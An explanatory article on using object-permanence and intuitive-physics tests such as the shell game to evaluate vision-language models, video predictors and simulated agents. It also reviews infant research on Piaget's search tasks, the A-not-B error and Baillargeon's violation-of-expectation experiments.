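# Object permanence and intuitive physics as tests of machine understanding

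## What the tests measure and what would make them valid

Object permanence is the knowledge that an object still exists, somewhere in particular, while the observer cannot perceive it. Someone who sees a ball roll behind a sofa expects to find it there. The Swiss psychologist Jean Piaget first studied this knowledge by hiding toys from infants, and other researchers have since run similar tests on monkeys, dogs, crows and cuttlefish. Since the late 2010s, computer scientists have adapted the tests for machines.

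Object permanence is one part of what psychologists call intuitive physics, the untaught expectations that people and animals have about how objects move, support, block and hide one another. Another part is solidity, the principle that two solid objects cannot occupy the same space, so a ball stops at a wall instead of passing through it. Both matter during occlusion, when one object hides another by standing in front of it, covering it or containing it. Intuitive physics can differ from textbook physics. *Cognitive Science-Inspired Evaluation of Core Capabilities for Object Understanding in AI* (Rutar, Markelius and colleagues, 2025) describes research on intuitive physics as concerned more with what untrained people and animals believe about objects than with what objects really are.

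Infants and animals cannot answer questions, so the psychologists who study them had to build tests that work without words. These tests also appeal to people who study machines, because language models have trained on a great deal of text about balls, cups and gravity, and their fluent, correct answers to written questions may owe more to that text than to any grasp of the scene. *A Little Less Conversation, a Little More Action, Please* (Mecattaf, Slater and colleagues, 2024) adds that written question sets are fixed, so they can leak into the training data of later models, and that nobody has checked them independently, for instance by trying them on people or animals. Experiments from animal laboratories already have results from animals for comparison.

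### One ball, three cups, five tests

In the shell game, someone puts a ball under one of three identical, opaque cups and slides the cups to swap their positions, two at a time. To know where the ball ends up, an observer needs object permanence (the ball still exists under its cup) and solidity (the ball cannot pass through the side of the cup, so it moves with the cup). The observer also has to keep track of which identical cup holds the ball.

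The oldest test of object permanence is the search task, which the subject passes by finding a hidden object, such as a ball under a cup. Piaget's tests with hidden toys are search tasks.

Experimenters can also use the violation-of-expectation method, which compares responses to an impossible event and a matched possible one. For example, a hand lifts a cup that must have a ball under it, and the ball is missing in one trial but present in the other. Researchers usually measure how long infants look at each event, while for machines they compute a surprise score, which measures how far a video departs from what the model predicted.

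Or the experimenter can simply ask which cup contains the ball at the end. With three cups, guessing is right one time in three.

Experimenters can test a model that generates video in a different way, by stopping the video before anyone lifts a cup, having the model generate the rest, and checking where the ball appears.

The last option is to build the cups into a simulated room and have the system steer a body to the ball. The result then depends partly on the control interface, the set of commands that move the body, which can range from motor forces to instructions in words. A system that identifies the right cup can still fail the test by steering into a wall.

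Tests in which the system reacts, answers questions or continues a video are passive, because the system cannot change what it sees. Tests in which it searches or steers are action tests, because the score depends on the effects of its actions in a real or simulated world. Researchers disagree about whether action tests measure understanding better than passive tests.

Researchers give these tests to three kinds of machine. The first is the video predictor, a neural network that learns by filling in missing or future parts of videos, either as pixels or as internal features. It usually can't use language, so experimenters judge it by its prediction errors or by the footage it generates.

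A vision-language model is a language model that also takes images or video as input and outputs text. It typically receives a video as a series of sampled frames, sometimes only one per second, so a quick swap of objects can happen between frames.

An agent in a simulated world is a program that controls a body in a computer-generated space with its own physics. It receives a view from the body, issues a command and receives the next view. The program may be a network that learned by trial and reward, or a language model that writes commands for other software to turn into movement.

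### Competence and performance

Competence is what a system knows, and performance is what it shows in a given task. A test measures only performance, so inferring competence from the result can overestimate or underestimate what the system knows. The shell game provides an example of each error.

A model can easily pass a cup-game test without understanding object permanence if the cups look different. The Perception Test, a benchmark of filmed scenes with questions about them, includes 189 clips of cup games. Liu and Lee (2026) reviewed these clips in *Can Vision-Language Models Solve the Shell Game?* and found that many used cups that were transparent or easy to tell apart, so a model could pick the right cup from a single frame and ignore the shuffling. Google's Gemini-3-Pro scored 80% on the full set. On the 65 clips with three identical opaque cups and at least one swap, it scored 31%,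 slightly below the 33% expected from guessing.

Liu and Lee then generated their own set, VET-Bench, with 50 cup videos and 50 card videos of five swaps each. No single frame reveals the target, and each swap lasts two seconds, so sampling one frame a second is enough to follow it. In March 2026, every existing model they tried scored near chance. In October, however, *Ask About the Right Moment* (2026) reported that OpenAI's GPT-6.1 got all 56 of its card videos right. Those videos came from the VET-Bench generator, but the researchers had never released them, so they could not have been in the model's training data. A more general guard against shortcuts is the minimal pair, two test items that are alike except for the one feature that determines the right answer, such as two videos of identical cups that differ in a single swap.

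It is harder to establish that a model failed a test despite having the knowledge being tested. When nobody moved the cups, most models in Liu and Lee's experiments answered almost perfectly, but Gemini-3-Pro often answered incorrectly. It identified the starting cup, described a long series of swaps that had never happened, and followed them to the wrong answer. When the question was about the start of the video instead of the end, its accuracy was again near-perfect. So the model had registered where the ball was and made its error afterwards. This is weak evidence of object permanence, because the ball is visible in the opening frames and a question about the start can be answered from those frames alone.

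Molmo2 is a cleaner case. Its developers trained it extensively to trace objects through video, yet when a user asked where the Queen of Hearts was at the end, it gave a one-word answer and did about as well as chance. Liu and Lee then trained it for three minutes on 300 text-only examples in which a list of coordinates at half-second intervals came before the answer, and its accuracy rose to 91%. Such brief training on text can hardly have taught the model to follow objects on a screen, so it already had the ability but did not use it when asked directly.

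There is a mathematical reason why writing out the steps might help. Each swap is a permutation of the objects' positions, and the final arrangement is the composition of all of them in order:

π = π<sub>T−1</sub> ∘ … ∘ π<sub>1</sub> ∘ π<sub>0</sub>

Here π<sub>t</sub> is the rearrangement between frame t and the next frame. Liu and Lee prove that, for any fixed number of identical objects, five or more, deciding whether π returns every object to its starting place is complete for the complexity class NC¹, meaning it is as hard as any problem in that class. A transformer, the type of network behind these models, has a fixed number of layers. If it must answer without writing out steps, it can solve only problems in a class called TC⁰, which most theorists believe is smaller than NC¹. If they are right, no such network can follow arbitrarily long shuffles in one pass, however it is trained.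 Writing down intermediate positions removes that limit. The proof does not cover three cups, where shortcuts may exist, but it does mean that asking for a one-word answer and asking for a worked answer can be different tests of the same network.

### Construct and predictive validity

Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures the ability it is named after. The shell game is a poor test of object permanence alone, because a system could have object permanence and still lose track of which cup the ball is under. Keeping the cups still only partly fixes this, because a system can then pass by repeating where it last saw the ball. Psychologists have had a similar argument about infants' looking times. *Great expectations* (Stahl and Kibbe, 2022) defends the construct validity of violation of expectation, a method used in thousands of studies.

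Rutar and colleagues argue that existing AI benchmarks can detect single abilities but not whether a system can make them work together. Designers often give a system information that it should have had to produce using another ability. Liu and Lee describe an example in VideoReasonBench, whose cup videos have arrows drawn on the frames to mark each swap. Gemini-2.5-Pro scored 56% on that benchmark but stayed near chance on VET-Bench, where it had to detect the swaps itself. Following marked swaps is a real ability, but a person playing a shell game mainly needs to see the swaps.

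Predictive validity is how well a test score predicts success in another task that matters. In *Perception and the Representative Design of Psychological Experiments* (1956), the psychologist Egon Brunswik described a test that lacked it. During the Second World War, medical examiners tested recruits' depth perception by having them line up rods at equal distance, with almost no cue except the difference between the two eyes' views. Brunswik reported that scores had no appreciable correlation with how well flyers judged depth in tasks such as landing an aeroplane. He thought nobody should have expected a correlation, since pilots use quite different cues when landing. But he also wrote that a test that seems unrelated to the task may be the better choice if the statistics favour it.

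### Ecological validity

The term "ecological validity" is also Brunswik's, and he used it narrowly. The light that reaches the eye does not determine how far away an object is, so a perceiver relies on cues. A cue's ecological validity is its correlation with the thing it signals, across situations in the perceiver's surroundings. A validity of 0 means the cue is useless, at least on its own, and 1 means it is perfect. Brunswik reported preliminary figures from Stanford Seidner, a doctoral student who had measured cues to distance in magazine photographs. Height in the picture correlated with real distance at about .6, the number of items between two objects at about .4, and brightness at about .2. These figures came from only 75 instances in 12 pictures. Brunswik had no figure for occlusion, but he supposed its validity to be extreme, since an object that covers another is nearer.

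Ecological validity in this sense is a property of cues, not tests. A cup's appearance is an excellent cue to where the ball is if the cup is distinctive, but no cue if all three cups are identical. Brunswik held that a well-adjusted perceiver relies most on the most valid cues. By that standard, a model that picks the distinctive cup in a filmed clip is behaving sensibly, and anyone who treats its score as a measure of tracking is mistaken.

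Brunswik used a separate term, representative design, for his rule that experimenters should sample situations as well as people. He complained that psychologists took care to sample people but then tested them on a handful of situations the experimenter had made up. In one study, a recorder interrupted a student during her daily routine and had her estimate the size of whatever she was attending to. Across 93 situations, her estimates correlated with the measured sizes at about .99. The textbook illusion that vertical lines look longer than horizontal ones did not appear, but the sample included only 25 vertical extents, too few to rule it out. Brunswik said the work took an almost inordinate amount of time.

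Wolf (2005), in *Fundamental Principles of Brunswik's Representative Design*, collects Brunswik's statements on representative design, including a call to draw tests from "the universe of the requirements a person happens to face". Hammond (1998), in *Representative Design*, says that results generalise only to circumstances the researcher has sampled. Hammond expected computers to make such sampling easier because they can replay or invent situations. But if a simulator produces a million shell games that all have three cups and five swaps, the results generalise only to games with that many cups and swaps.

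According to Hammond, authors began to conflate the two ideas in about the 1970s, when they started using "ecological validity" to express the hope that a result would hold outside the laboratory. That is now the term's ordinary meaning. Schmuckler (2026), in *Ecological Validity*, defines it as the degree to which a research context is indicative of real-world environments, or generalises to them. Clinicians use the term differently. *Utilizing Technology to Enhance the Ecological Validity of Cognitive and Functional Assessments*, a review of tests for people with schizophrenia, gives the common definition as a predictive relationship between test scores and everyday behaviour. It treats likeness to daily life, which it calls verisimilitude, as one dimension of the concept, assessed by judgement rather than measurement.

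Mark Schmuckler, a psychologist at the University of Toronto Scarborough, tried in 2001 to make the loose sense more usable by splitting it into setting, stimuli and response. A test can be lifelike in one respect and artificial in another. The Perception Test shows real cups on film, but the response is a choice between written options. An agent steering through a simulated room gives a more natural response, but to much less natural stimuli. Infant researchers often choose artificial stimuli deliberately, such as simple animations. In *Simplicity and validity in infant research*, Kominsky, Lucca and colleagues discuss how this allows more control and more precise inference but makes the stimuli less like an infant's daily life.

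Holleman, Hooge and colleagues (2020), in *The 'Real-World Approach' and Its Problems*, doubt that the split is enough, because someone must still decide what counts as natural or complex. They cite a dispute from the end of the nineteenth century over Edward Thorndike's studies of learning in cats, which he shut in boxes that opened with a latch. Wesley Mills objected that cats in small enclosures cannot be expected to act naturally, and Thorndike replied that Mills had called the situations unnatural without naming anything concretely wrong with them. Holleman and colleagues think much present-day talk of ecological validity has the same fault, because researchers rarely state which definition they use or how they judged a study by it. Schmuckler partly agrees. He complains that researchers use the term as a "checkbox" for their own work or a "cudgel" against other people's, but he sees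 no harm in its meaning having changed since Brunswik.

Holleman and colleagues advise researchers to drop the appeal to the "real world" and name the context of interest. For the shell game, that context might be a warehouse where a robot has to remember which of several identical bins holds a part. The tester would need to know how many bins there are, how often people move them and how long the robot loses sight of them, and would draw test cases from those ranges. Only a trial in the warehouse can show whether the scores predict how often the robot opens the right bin.

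## Searching for a hidden toy: Piaget's tests and the A-not-B error

Piaget developed his search tasks with his own three children, Jacqueline, Lucienne and Laurent. He described the results in *La Construction du réel chez l'enfant* (1937), translated into English as *The Construction of Reality in the Child* (1954). In the simplest task, he covered an attractive toy with a cloth while the child watched, and noted whether the child lifted the cloth. In harder versions, he moved the toy from one hiding place to another, either in full view or while something concealed it. He concluded that infants build the idea of a permanent object in six stages.

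| Stage | Approximate age | What the child does when an object disappears |
|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | Birth to 4 months | Keeps looking where a person or thing vanished, but tries nothing new to bring it back |
| 3 | 4 to 9 months | Looks ahead along a moving object's path and retrieves a half-covered toy, but ignores a fully covered one |
| 4 | 9 to 12 months | Removes a cover to get a toy, but may return to an old hiding place after watching the toy go into a new one |
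| 5 | 12 to 18 months | Searches in the last place the toy visibly went, but cannot allow for moves made out of sight |
| 6 | From 16 to 18 months | Allows for unseen moves and checks every place the toy could be |

Other researchers put the start of stage 4 nearer eight months. Otherwise the sequence has held up well, and Baillargeon, Spelke and Wasserman wrote in *Object permanence in five-month-old infants* (1985) that investigators had accepted it with few modifications. However, they questioned Piaget's explanation of it.

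### Why Piaget counted only search

Piaget had seen much younger infants behave as if hidden things still existed. When his son Laurent was two months old, Piaget kept appearing at about the same spot above the bassinet, and Laurent watched that spot while Piaget was out of sight. By stage 3, infants who lose sight of a moving object look for it further along its path.

Piaget thought these infants were only continuing or repeating an action. An infant already turning to follow a toy keeps turning, and sometimes the toy comes back into view. Piaget believed the infant treats the toy as something the action produces. His evidence was that infants gave up if the action failed. From about nine months, an infant who cannot reach a ball behind a cushion will lift the cushion, pull it aside or feel behind it. Piaget took this variety as a sign that the infant thinks of the ball as in a particular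 place, whatever the infant is doing.

Piaget also considered whether younger infants were too clumsy to search. He argued that if they were, they should start searching as soon as they learned to grasp what they see, between three and six months, but they start much later. He tested Jacqueline at nine months by putting an eraser on her lap and blocking her view of it with his hand just as she reached for it. She stopped at once, as though it no longer existed. But if her finger was already touching the eraser when he blocked her view, she kept going until she had it. He repeated this about ten times with the same result.

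The eraser test is suggestive, but it involved only one child, and searching takes more than the ability to grasp. Baillargeon and colleagues point out that an infant must move the cloth to get the toy, and that Piaget himself found that infants begin to perform this kind of two-step action at about nine months. An infant could therefore know that the toy is under the cloth months before being able to plan how to get it.

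Munakata, McClelland and colleagues (1997) tested this objection in *Rethinking Infant Knowledge*. They trained seven-month-olds in the actions needed to retrieve a toy, then compared trials in which the toy was visible with trials in which it was hidden. The actions were equally demanding in both cases, so if planning were the only difficulty, hiding the toy should have made no difference. But the infants made more retrievals aimed at the toy when they could see it.

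So hiding the toy does cause a problem of its own. Munakata and colleagues propose that knowledge of a hidden object comes in degrees, and they reject the assumption that an infant either has the principle of object permanence or does not. They therefore do not conclude that infants lack object permanence until they can search. In their model, one layer of a neural network represents what is currently visible. A higher layer receives input from that layer and from its own previous state, so it can stay active for a while after an object disappears. Its activity generates a prediction of what will come into view, and the infant looks longer when the prediction doesn't match what appears. A weak trace of the object may be enough to produce this longer look but too weak to guide a reach.

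This could also explain why five-month-old infants reach for objects in the dark. A cloth gives the infant visual evidence that there is no toy, which competes with the memory of it, while darkness gives no evidence either way. However, "strong enough to look but not to reach" could be made to fit any result after the fact. Munakata and colleagues partly addressed this problem by building simulations that gradually learned to represent hidden objects and reproduced both the successes and the failures.

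They also warn against reading principles into behaviour. Kepler's laws describe how the planets move, though planets do not reason, and infants could likewise look longer at impossible events without reasoning from a principle of object permanence.

### The A-not-B task

Infants who have begun to search for hidden objects make a mistake called the A-not-B error. Dunn and Bremner (2019) used a version of the task in *Investigating the social environment of the A‐not‐B search task*. A nine-month-old sits at a table with two shallow wells 18 cm apart. The experimenter lowers a toy in and out of well A three times, counting aloud to hold the infant's attention, then covers both wells with identical black cloths. After five seconds, the experimenter pulls the infant's chair up to the table and lets the infant search. This happens five times, and most infants find the toy. The experimenter then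 repeats the procedure at well B, in full view of the infant.

Of the 16 infants who took the standard version, 15 searched correctly on the last A trial, but only three did on the first B trial. The other 13 searched at A.

In *Object Concept*, Johnson (2020) counts hundreds of successful replications of the A-not-B error with infants of 8 to 12 months. In *The A-Not-B Error*, Marcovitch and Zelazo (1999) pooled 107 results from the literature, following an earlier analysis which found that the error depended on the infant's age, the delay before searching and the number of hiding places.

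Piaget thought the error showed that infants have an incomplete concept of an object. At this stage, he believed, the infant has not separated the toy from the action of finding it at A, and so repeats that action to get the toy. He saw a trace of the same confusion in one of his daughters at 15 months. She had just seen him in the garden, but when someone asked where papa was, she pointed to his office window. She was only one child, however, and may have misunderstood the question. The effect of delay is a more general problem for Piaget's account. Infants who lack the concept should make the error as often with or without a delay, but ten-month-olds make it more often after five seconds than when they can search immediately.

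### Memory, habit and the experimenter's eyes

Other researchers took the effect of delay as a sign that infants forget where the toy went. Diamond and Goldman-Rakic (1989), in *Comparison of human infants and rhesus monkeys on Piaget's AB task*, proposed that infants make the error because they struggle both to hold the new location in mind and to suppress a reach that has just succeeded.

Adele Diamond tested 25 infants every two weeks, from the age at which they first uncovered a hidden toy until they were a year old. She hid the toy in one of two wells and switched wells after an infant had searched correctly one to three times in a row. Infants found the toy 79% of the time when it stayed in the same well after a correct search, but only 34% of the time when she switched wells. Guessing would give 50%, so the infants were systematically choosing the old well. Video recordings showed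 them looking at the hiding on 99% of trials, so they had been paying attention.

The delay needed to produce the error grew from about two seconds at seven and a half months to six seconds at nine months and more than ten at a year. Diamond tested six infants older than 11 months at two delays in the same session. Cutting the delay by two or three seconds eliminated the errors in all six.

Diamond and Goldman-Rakic then gave the task to adult rhesus monkeys, with food in place of the toy. Four of the monkeys had had the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex, an area near the front of the brain, surgically removed. Three others had lost part of the parietal cortex, further back, and three had had no operation. After a two-second delay, the prefrontal group chose correctly on 63% of trials and both other groups on 98%. The prefrontal monkeys also made the same kind of mistake as the infants, scoring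 82% when the food stayed in the well where they had just found it and 46% when it moved.

These adult monkeys probably still believed that the hidden food existed, because when they picked the wrong well, they tried the other one if the experimenter let them. The experiment is therefore good evidence that an animal can make the A-not-B error for reasons other than a missing object concept. It is weaker evidence about why infants make the error, because an immature brain and a damaged one could produce the same mistake in different ways.

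Some results are hard to explain by memory and inhibition. Infants make the error after merely watching the experimenter hide and reveal the toy at A, when they have no successful reach to suppress. Bremner and Knowles (1984) found infants reaching to A while the toy lay uncovered at B, so they had nothing to remember. Munakata and colleagues doubt that the reaches in that study are true A-not-B errors. They cite an experiment by Sophian and Yengo (1985) with a third location, in which infants who reached to the wrong place for a visible toy chose the third location as often as A. That looks more like random error than a return to the old hiding place.

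Esther Thelen, Linda Smith and their colleagues ran the task without a hidden toy. An experimenter repeatedly drew an infant's attention to one of two objects on a table, and the infant reached for it. When the experimenter then drew attention to the other object, infants of 8 to 10 months looked at it but reached for the first one. On this account, each reach leaves a trace that makes another reach to the same place more likely. The cue at B makes a reach to B more likely, but its effect fades during the delay, and the infant reaches toward whichever place has the stronger influence at that moment. Smith and Thelen also found that standing 10-month-olds up for the B trial could get them to search correctly. They attributed this to the change in posture, which weakened the influence of the earlier, seated reaches.

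Diamond replied in *Looking closely at infants* that the task without a toy differs from the standard A-not-B task in several key ways. An infant can make a similar mistake when nothing is hidden, so the mistake alone doesn't show that the infant has a faulty concept of hidden objects. But Diamond's point is fair, because this result doesn't prove that repeated reaching is the whole cause when there is a toy to remember.

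Another possibility is that the experimenter misleads the infant. Experimenters usually smile, make eye contact and talk to the infant while hiding the toy at A. Topál and colleagues (2008) suggested that infants take this as a lesson about where to look. In their experiment, 81% of infants made the error when the experimenter did this, 48% when the experimenter sat sideways and did not communicate, and 41% when a curtain concealed the experimenter. Dunn and Bremner object that 48% and 41% are close to chance. The experimenter's odd behaviour may have distracted infants so that they searched at random, which would lower the error rate even if they had no better idea where the toy was.

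Dunn and Bremner assigned 48 infants to three groups of 16 and varied only where the experimenter looked during the B trials.

| Experimenter's gaze on B trials | Infants correct on first B trial | Average errors across B trials |
|---|---|---|
| Straight ahead (standard) | 3 of 16 | 2.75 |
| Towards B | 6 of 16 | 1.31 |
| Towards A | 4 of 16 | 3.0 |

Looking towards B helped infants correct themselves sooner, so they were not searching at random. But ten of the 16 still went to A first, too many for misleading social cues to be the only cause. Dunn and Bremner think Smith and Thelen's dynamic account fits their results best, because it allows gaze to be one influence among several. That flexibility also makes the account harder to refute.

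### Looking at one place and reaching for another

If infants know where the toy is but cannot stop themselves reaching to A, they might look at B as they reach. Diamond noticed that some infants did this. Hofstadter and Reznick compared infants who had to reach on B trials with infants who watched the experimenter retrieve the toy. Those who reached made errors, while those who only watched looked at the correct hiding place. However, Smith and colleagues found that infants generally looked where they reached, and Bell and Adams found no significant difference between looking and reaching versions of the task.

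In the late 1980s, Renée Baillargeon and colleagues found that eight-month-olds also look longer when someone retrieves a toy from the wrong place. Their experiments left out the switch from A to B after repeated searches, which is the part of the task that causes the error. The results therefore don't prove that the error disappears when infants don't have to reach, though researchers often cite them as proof.

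Dunn and Bremner measured expectation differently, by counting how often infants looked at the experimenter after searching. In the standard version of the task, infants averaged 1.45 looks per trial after a wrong reach and none after a correct one. Dunn and Bremner infer that infants expected the toy at A and were puzzled not to find it, contrary to the idea that they knew it was at B. Infants did look up after finding the toy at B if the experimenter had been staring at A, which suggests that the absence of looks after correct reaches wasn't just because they were busy with the toy.

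Self-correction is no easier to interpret. From nine months, the infants in Diamond's study reached for the other well after almost every error. They might have known all along that the toy was there, or they might have tried that well because it was the only one left.

### Two-year-olds at the wrong door

By the age of two, children can easily lift covers and open doors, and on Piaget's timetable they have finished all six stages. They should have no trouble finding a ball that has rolled against a wall. Five-month-old infants already look longer when a screen seems to pass through a hidden box, which suggests that they expect one solid object to stop another.

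Berthier and colleagues (2000) rolled a ball down a ramp behind a panel with four doors. A wall stood across the ramp, its top visible above the panel, so the ball had to stop behind the door next to the wall. Two-year-olds often opened the wrong door. Hood, Carey and Prasada (2000) found that two-year-olds also failed to use a solid shelf to work out where a dropped ball had landed.

The contrast with infants is a problem for the view that both tests measure the same knowledge. One possible explanation is that the infants never understood solidity and looked longer for some simpler reason. Another is that searching requires more than looking. An infant who sees an impossible event only has to register that something is wrong with it. A child choosing a door has to notice the wall, work out where it stops an unseen ball, match that place to a door and reach for that door instead of a more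 tempting one.

Some evidence suggests that the act of reaching contributes to children's search errors. Rivière and Lécuyer (2008) gave 29-month-olds a search task in which the toy changed places out of sight. The children typically chose wrongly, but they did significantly better with weighted bands on their wrists. Arterberry, Hespos and Herth (2017), in *Integration of Thought and Action*, used the same task with 35 children aged 24 months and found that arm weights improved their accuracy too. The weights gave the children no information about where the toy was, but may have slowed the reach enough for them to use what they already knew. The weights could also have made them pay more attention from the start.

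A child who chooses the wrong door may therefore not expect the wall to stop the ball, may expect this but not connect it to a door, or may know the right door and still reach for another. All three would produce the same wrong choice, so to tell them apart, an experimenter has to change one demand at a time and see whether the child's search improves. Munakata and colleagues did this by leaving the toy in view, and Diamond did it by shortening the delay.

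## The rotating screen: inferring what infants expect from how long they look

Some infants never search for hidden toys, so experimenters cannot study them by trying to improve their search. In the 1960s and 1970s, the psychologist T. G. R. Bower therefore looked for signs of object permanence that did not require searching. For example, he moved an object behind a screen and recorded whether infants looked ahead to where it should come out. Other researchers could not repeat some of his results, and Piaget's theory could explain others as infants continuing an action they had already started.

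Baillargeon and colleagues wanted to measure a response that could not come from an infant continuing an action, so their 1985 experiment relied on the solidity of objects. If a visible object seems to pass through the place where a hidden object stands, an infant who finds this surprising must have taken the hidden object into account. They assumed that infants look longer at surprising events, so they measured looking time. This became the violation-of-expectation method.

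### One screen and one box

The 21 infants in the main experiment had a mean age of five months and twelve days. Each sat on a parent's lap in front of a small stage with a wooden screen hinged to its floor. At first there was no box on the stage. The screen lay flat, pointing towards the infant, then rose like a drawbridge and turned a full 180 degrees until it lay flat pointing away, before rotating back.

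The experimenters repeated this until the infant's interest dropped, as measured by looking time falling by half. Each trial ended when the infant looked away for two seconds. This decline in looking time is called habituation, and it took about seven trials on average.

An experimenter then put a yellow box behind the screen. In the possible event, the rising screen hid the box, touched it at 120 degrees and came back. In the impossible event, the screen hid the box but kept going through the full 180 degrees, then came back to reveal the box still in place. The experimenters created this illusion with a one-way mirror and a second stage, identical except that no box stood in the screen's path. When the screen reached 120 degrees, they switched the lights so that the infant saw the second stage. The two events alternated for up to three pairs of trials. Observers who could not see the stage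 watched the infant through peepholes and timed how long it looked.

In most habituation experiments, infants look longer at whatever is new. The new motion here was the 120-degree turn, so infants who had forgotten the box should have looked longer at the possible event. But infants might look longer at the impossible event just because they like larger movements. To check this, Baillargeon and colleagues tested 22 other infants with the box beside the screen, where it blocked nothing.

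| Hypothesis | Box behind the screen | Box beside the screen |
|---|---|---|
| Infants know the hidden box is there and expect it to stop the screen | Longer looks at 180° | Equal looks, or longer at 120° because that turn is new |
| Infants prefer the new motion | Longer looks at 120° | Longer looks at 120° |
| Infants prefer the larger motion | Longer looks at 180° | Longer looks at 180° |
| **Result** | **Longer looks at 180°** | **No overall preference** |

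Bogartz, Cashon and colleagues (2000) report in *Reply to Baillargeon, Aslin, and Munakata* that infants looked at the impossible event for about 25 seconds and at the possible one for about 14 when the box was behind the screen. When the box was beside the screen, looking times did not differ reliably overall, though infants who saw the 180-degree turn first looked longer at it on the first pair of trials.

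Of the three hypotheses, only the one in which infants understand object permanence and solidity fits both results. The infants also had to remember the box for at least three seconds, the time between the screen hiding the box and reaching it. Baillargeon and colleagues concluded that infants have object permanence at five months, and attributed their failure to search for hidden objects to the two-step action that searching requires. Like Munakata and colleagues, Shinskey, Bogartz and Poirier (2000) found no support for that explanation, but Shinskey and colleagues considered their findings consistent with young infants lacking object permanence.

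### Younger infants

Baillargeon (1987), in *Object Permanence in 3 1/2- and 4 1/2-Month-Old Infants*, repeated the experiment with a simpler trick. While the screen hid the box, an experimenter lowered the box out of the way on a platform. The box was taller, so in the possible event the screen stopped at 112 degrees. Baillargeon also removed the box from the control, because infants who saw a box beside the screen might have stared at it and ignored the screen.

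| Infants | What was behind the screen | Seconds looking at the 180° turn | Seconds looking at the shorter turn |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4½ months (12 infants) | Box | 29.2 | 17.7 |
| 4½ months (12) | Nothing | 15.1 | 16.2 |
| 3½ to 4 months, fast habituators (9) | Box | 23.8 | 14.7 |
| 3½ to 4 months, slow habituators (11) | Box | 23.5 | 27.7 |
| 3½ months, fast habituators (12) | Toy | 22.0 | 14.2 |
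| 3½ months, slow habituators (12) | Toy | 23.2 | 26.4 |

The result for infants of four and a half months was clear. Infants of three and a half months who saw the box showed no reliable difference overall in how long they looked at the two events. Baillargeon then noticed that those who had habituated within six or seven trials looked longer at the impossible event, while the rest did not. Splitting a group after seeing the results can produce false patterns, so Baillargeon tested 24 new infants with a Mr Potato Head toy in place of the box, split them by the same rule, and found the same pattern. This is decent evidence that some infants of three and a half months respond to the impossible event, but not that infants of that age generally do.

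Baillargeon left open how infants could know so early that objects persist. They might be born with this idea, or with a way of learning it from a few observations, such as seeing their own hands pass behind things. Either way, the explanation could not depend on perceptual or motor abilities that develop after the third month, which ruled out Piaget's account of how object permanence emerges.

### The familiarity objection

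The prediction that infants without object permanence would prefer the possible event depends on infants preferring what is new, which they don't always do. Margoni, Surian and Baillargeon (2024), in *The Violation-of-Expectation Paradigm*, describe an experiment by Rose and colleagues in which infants of three and a half months preferred a familiar object after looking at it for 10 seconds and a new one after 30 seconds. Six-month-olds made the same switch between 5 and 15 seconds. Infants seem to finish taking in one thing before they move on to the next.

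Bogartz, Shinskey and Schilling (2000), in *Object Permanence in Five-and-a-Half-Month-Old Infants?*, argued that infants looked longer at the impossible event because it contained the 180-degree turn they had already been shown. If they had not finished taking in that turn, they would want to see more of it, and they wouldn't need to know anything about the box.

Bogartz and colleagues turned the dispute into a small model. Let L be an infant's general level of looking. Let S be the effect of a change in the screen's turn since habituation, B the effect of a box appearing or disappearing, and P the effect of seeing something impossible. Each effect is added when it applies and subtracted when it does not. For infants habituated to the 180-degree turn without a box, this gives:

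impossible event = L − S + B + P

possible event = L + S + B − P

difference = 2P − 2S

S is positive if infants prefer a new motion and negative if they prefer the familiar one. Infants will look longer at the impossible event whenever P is greater than S. This happens if they recognise the event as impossible and have no preference about the motion (P positive, S zero), but also if they do not recognise it as impossible and prefer the familiar motion (P zero, S negative). The 1985 comparison of the two test events cannot distinguish these cases.

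To separate them, Bogartz and colleagues habituated 36 infants aged about five and a half months, in three groups of 12. One group saw the plain 180-degree turn, one saw the possible event and one saw the impossible event. All the infants then saw those three events and a 120-degree turn with no box, once each. Changes in the screen's turn and in the presence of the box predicted how long infants looked. Adding whether the event was impossible to the statistical model explained almost nothing more (p = 0.92).

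The infants also showed no sign of surprise during habituation. Those who watched the impossible event repeatedly looked at it for a total of 170 seconds before they habituated, compared with about 244 seconds for infants in the other two groups. If the event had surprised them, they should have taken longer to lose interest.

With only 12 infants per group and one look at each test event, the experiment could easily have missed a modest effect. The infants who went through the original sequence looked longer at the possible event than at the impossible one (18.7 seconds versus 13.9), but the difference was not reliable. Bogartz and colleagues then divided these infants by whether they preferred the familiar turn. The five who did showed the 1985 pattern, and the seven who did not showed the reverse. This is weak evidence because the infants were divided using the same looking times that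 the division was supposed to explain.

Their second experiment is more convincing. They showed 52 infants the screen turning, without a box, either three or seven times. After three trials, infants looked longer at whichever turn they had already seen, but after seven they no longer did. Among infants who had watched the 180-degree turn, those with three trials looked longer at the impossible event, while those with seven looked longer at the possible one. So incomplete familiarity can produce the 1985 result, but it may not have done so in 1985, because those infants had also watched about seven trials and all but one had met the habituation criterion.

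### What the controls can rule out

If infants simply wanted to see more of the 180-degree turn, they should also have looked longer at it when the box stood beside the screen or was absent, but overall they did not. Margoni and colleagues consider this the main answer to the familiarity objection.

In their reply, Bogartz and colleagues criticised both controls. They suggested that a box beside the screen might distract infants from the screen's motion, which was Baillargeon's reason for removing it. But without the box, the control infants were watching the same event they had just habituated to, which could cancel out any preference for large movements. Rivera, Wakeley and Langer (1999) had skipped habituation and found that infants preferred the 180-degree turn.

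The complaint about the control without a box is reasonable if the rival explanation is that infants like large movements. It fits badly with the familiarity explanation, which assumes that infants still want to see more of the 180-degree turn after habituation. If they were tired of the turn in the control, they should also have been tired of it in the main experiment, unless adding a box somehow revived their interest in the screen.

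The reply also pointed out a flaw in the timing of the 1985 events. Each cycle of the screen took 12 seconds in the impossible event and 8 in the possible one, but the box was visible for about two seconds per cycle in both. Infants looked at the impossible event for 25 seconds and the possible one for 14, so they saw the box for roughly four seconds in each. They might have looked until they had seen enough of the new box. This can't explain Baillargeon's 1987 result, because the box in that experiment was hidden for almost the same share of each cycle in both events. Bogartz and colleagues objected that the screen now spent more of the impossible event in motion, but the control without a box had the same timing, and infants showed no preference there.

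Some of their statistical complaints are stronger. The way the 1985 analysis counted repeated looks by the same infants made the result seem more certain than it was. In the 1987 study, the order of the events also affected the results. Infants who saw the 180-degree turn first looked longer at it, while those who saw the shorter turn first looked equally at both. Baillargeon dismissed this as common in infant research and of little theoretical interest. Bogartz and colleagues took it to mean that only half of the infants in the main condition showed the effect. But Baillargeon's averages for each order included both the infants who saw the box and those in the control, so they can't show how many infants in the main condition did.

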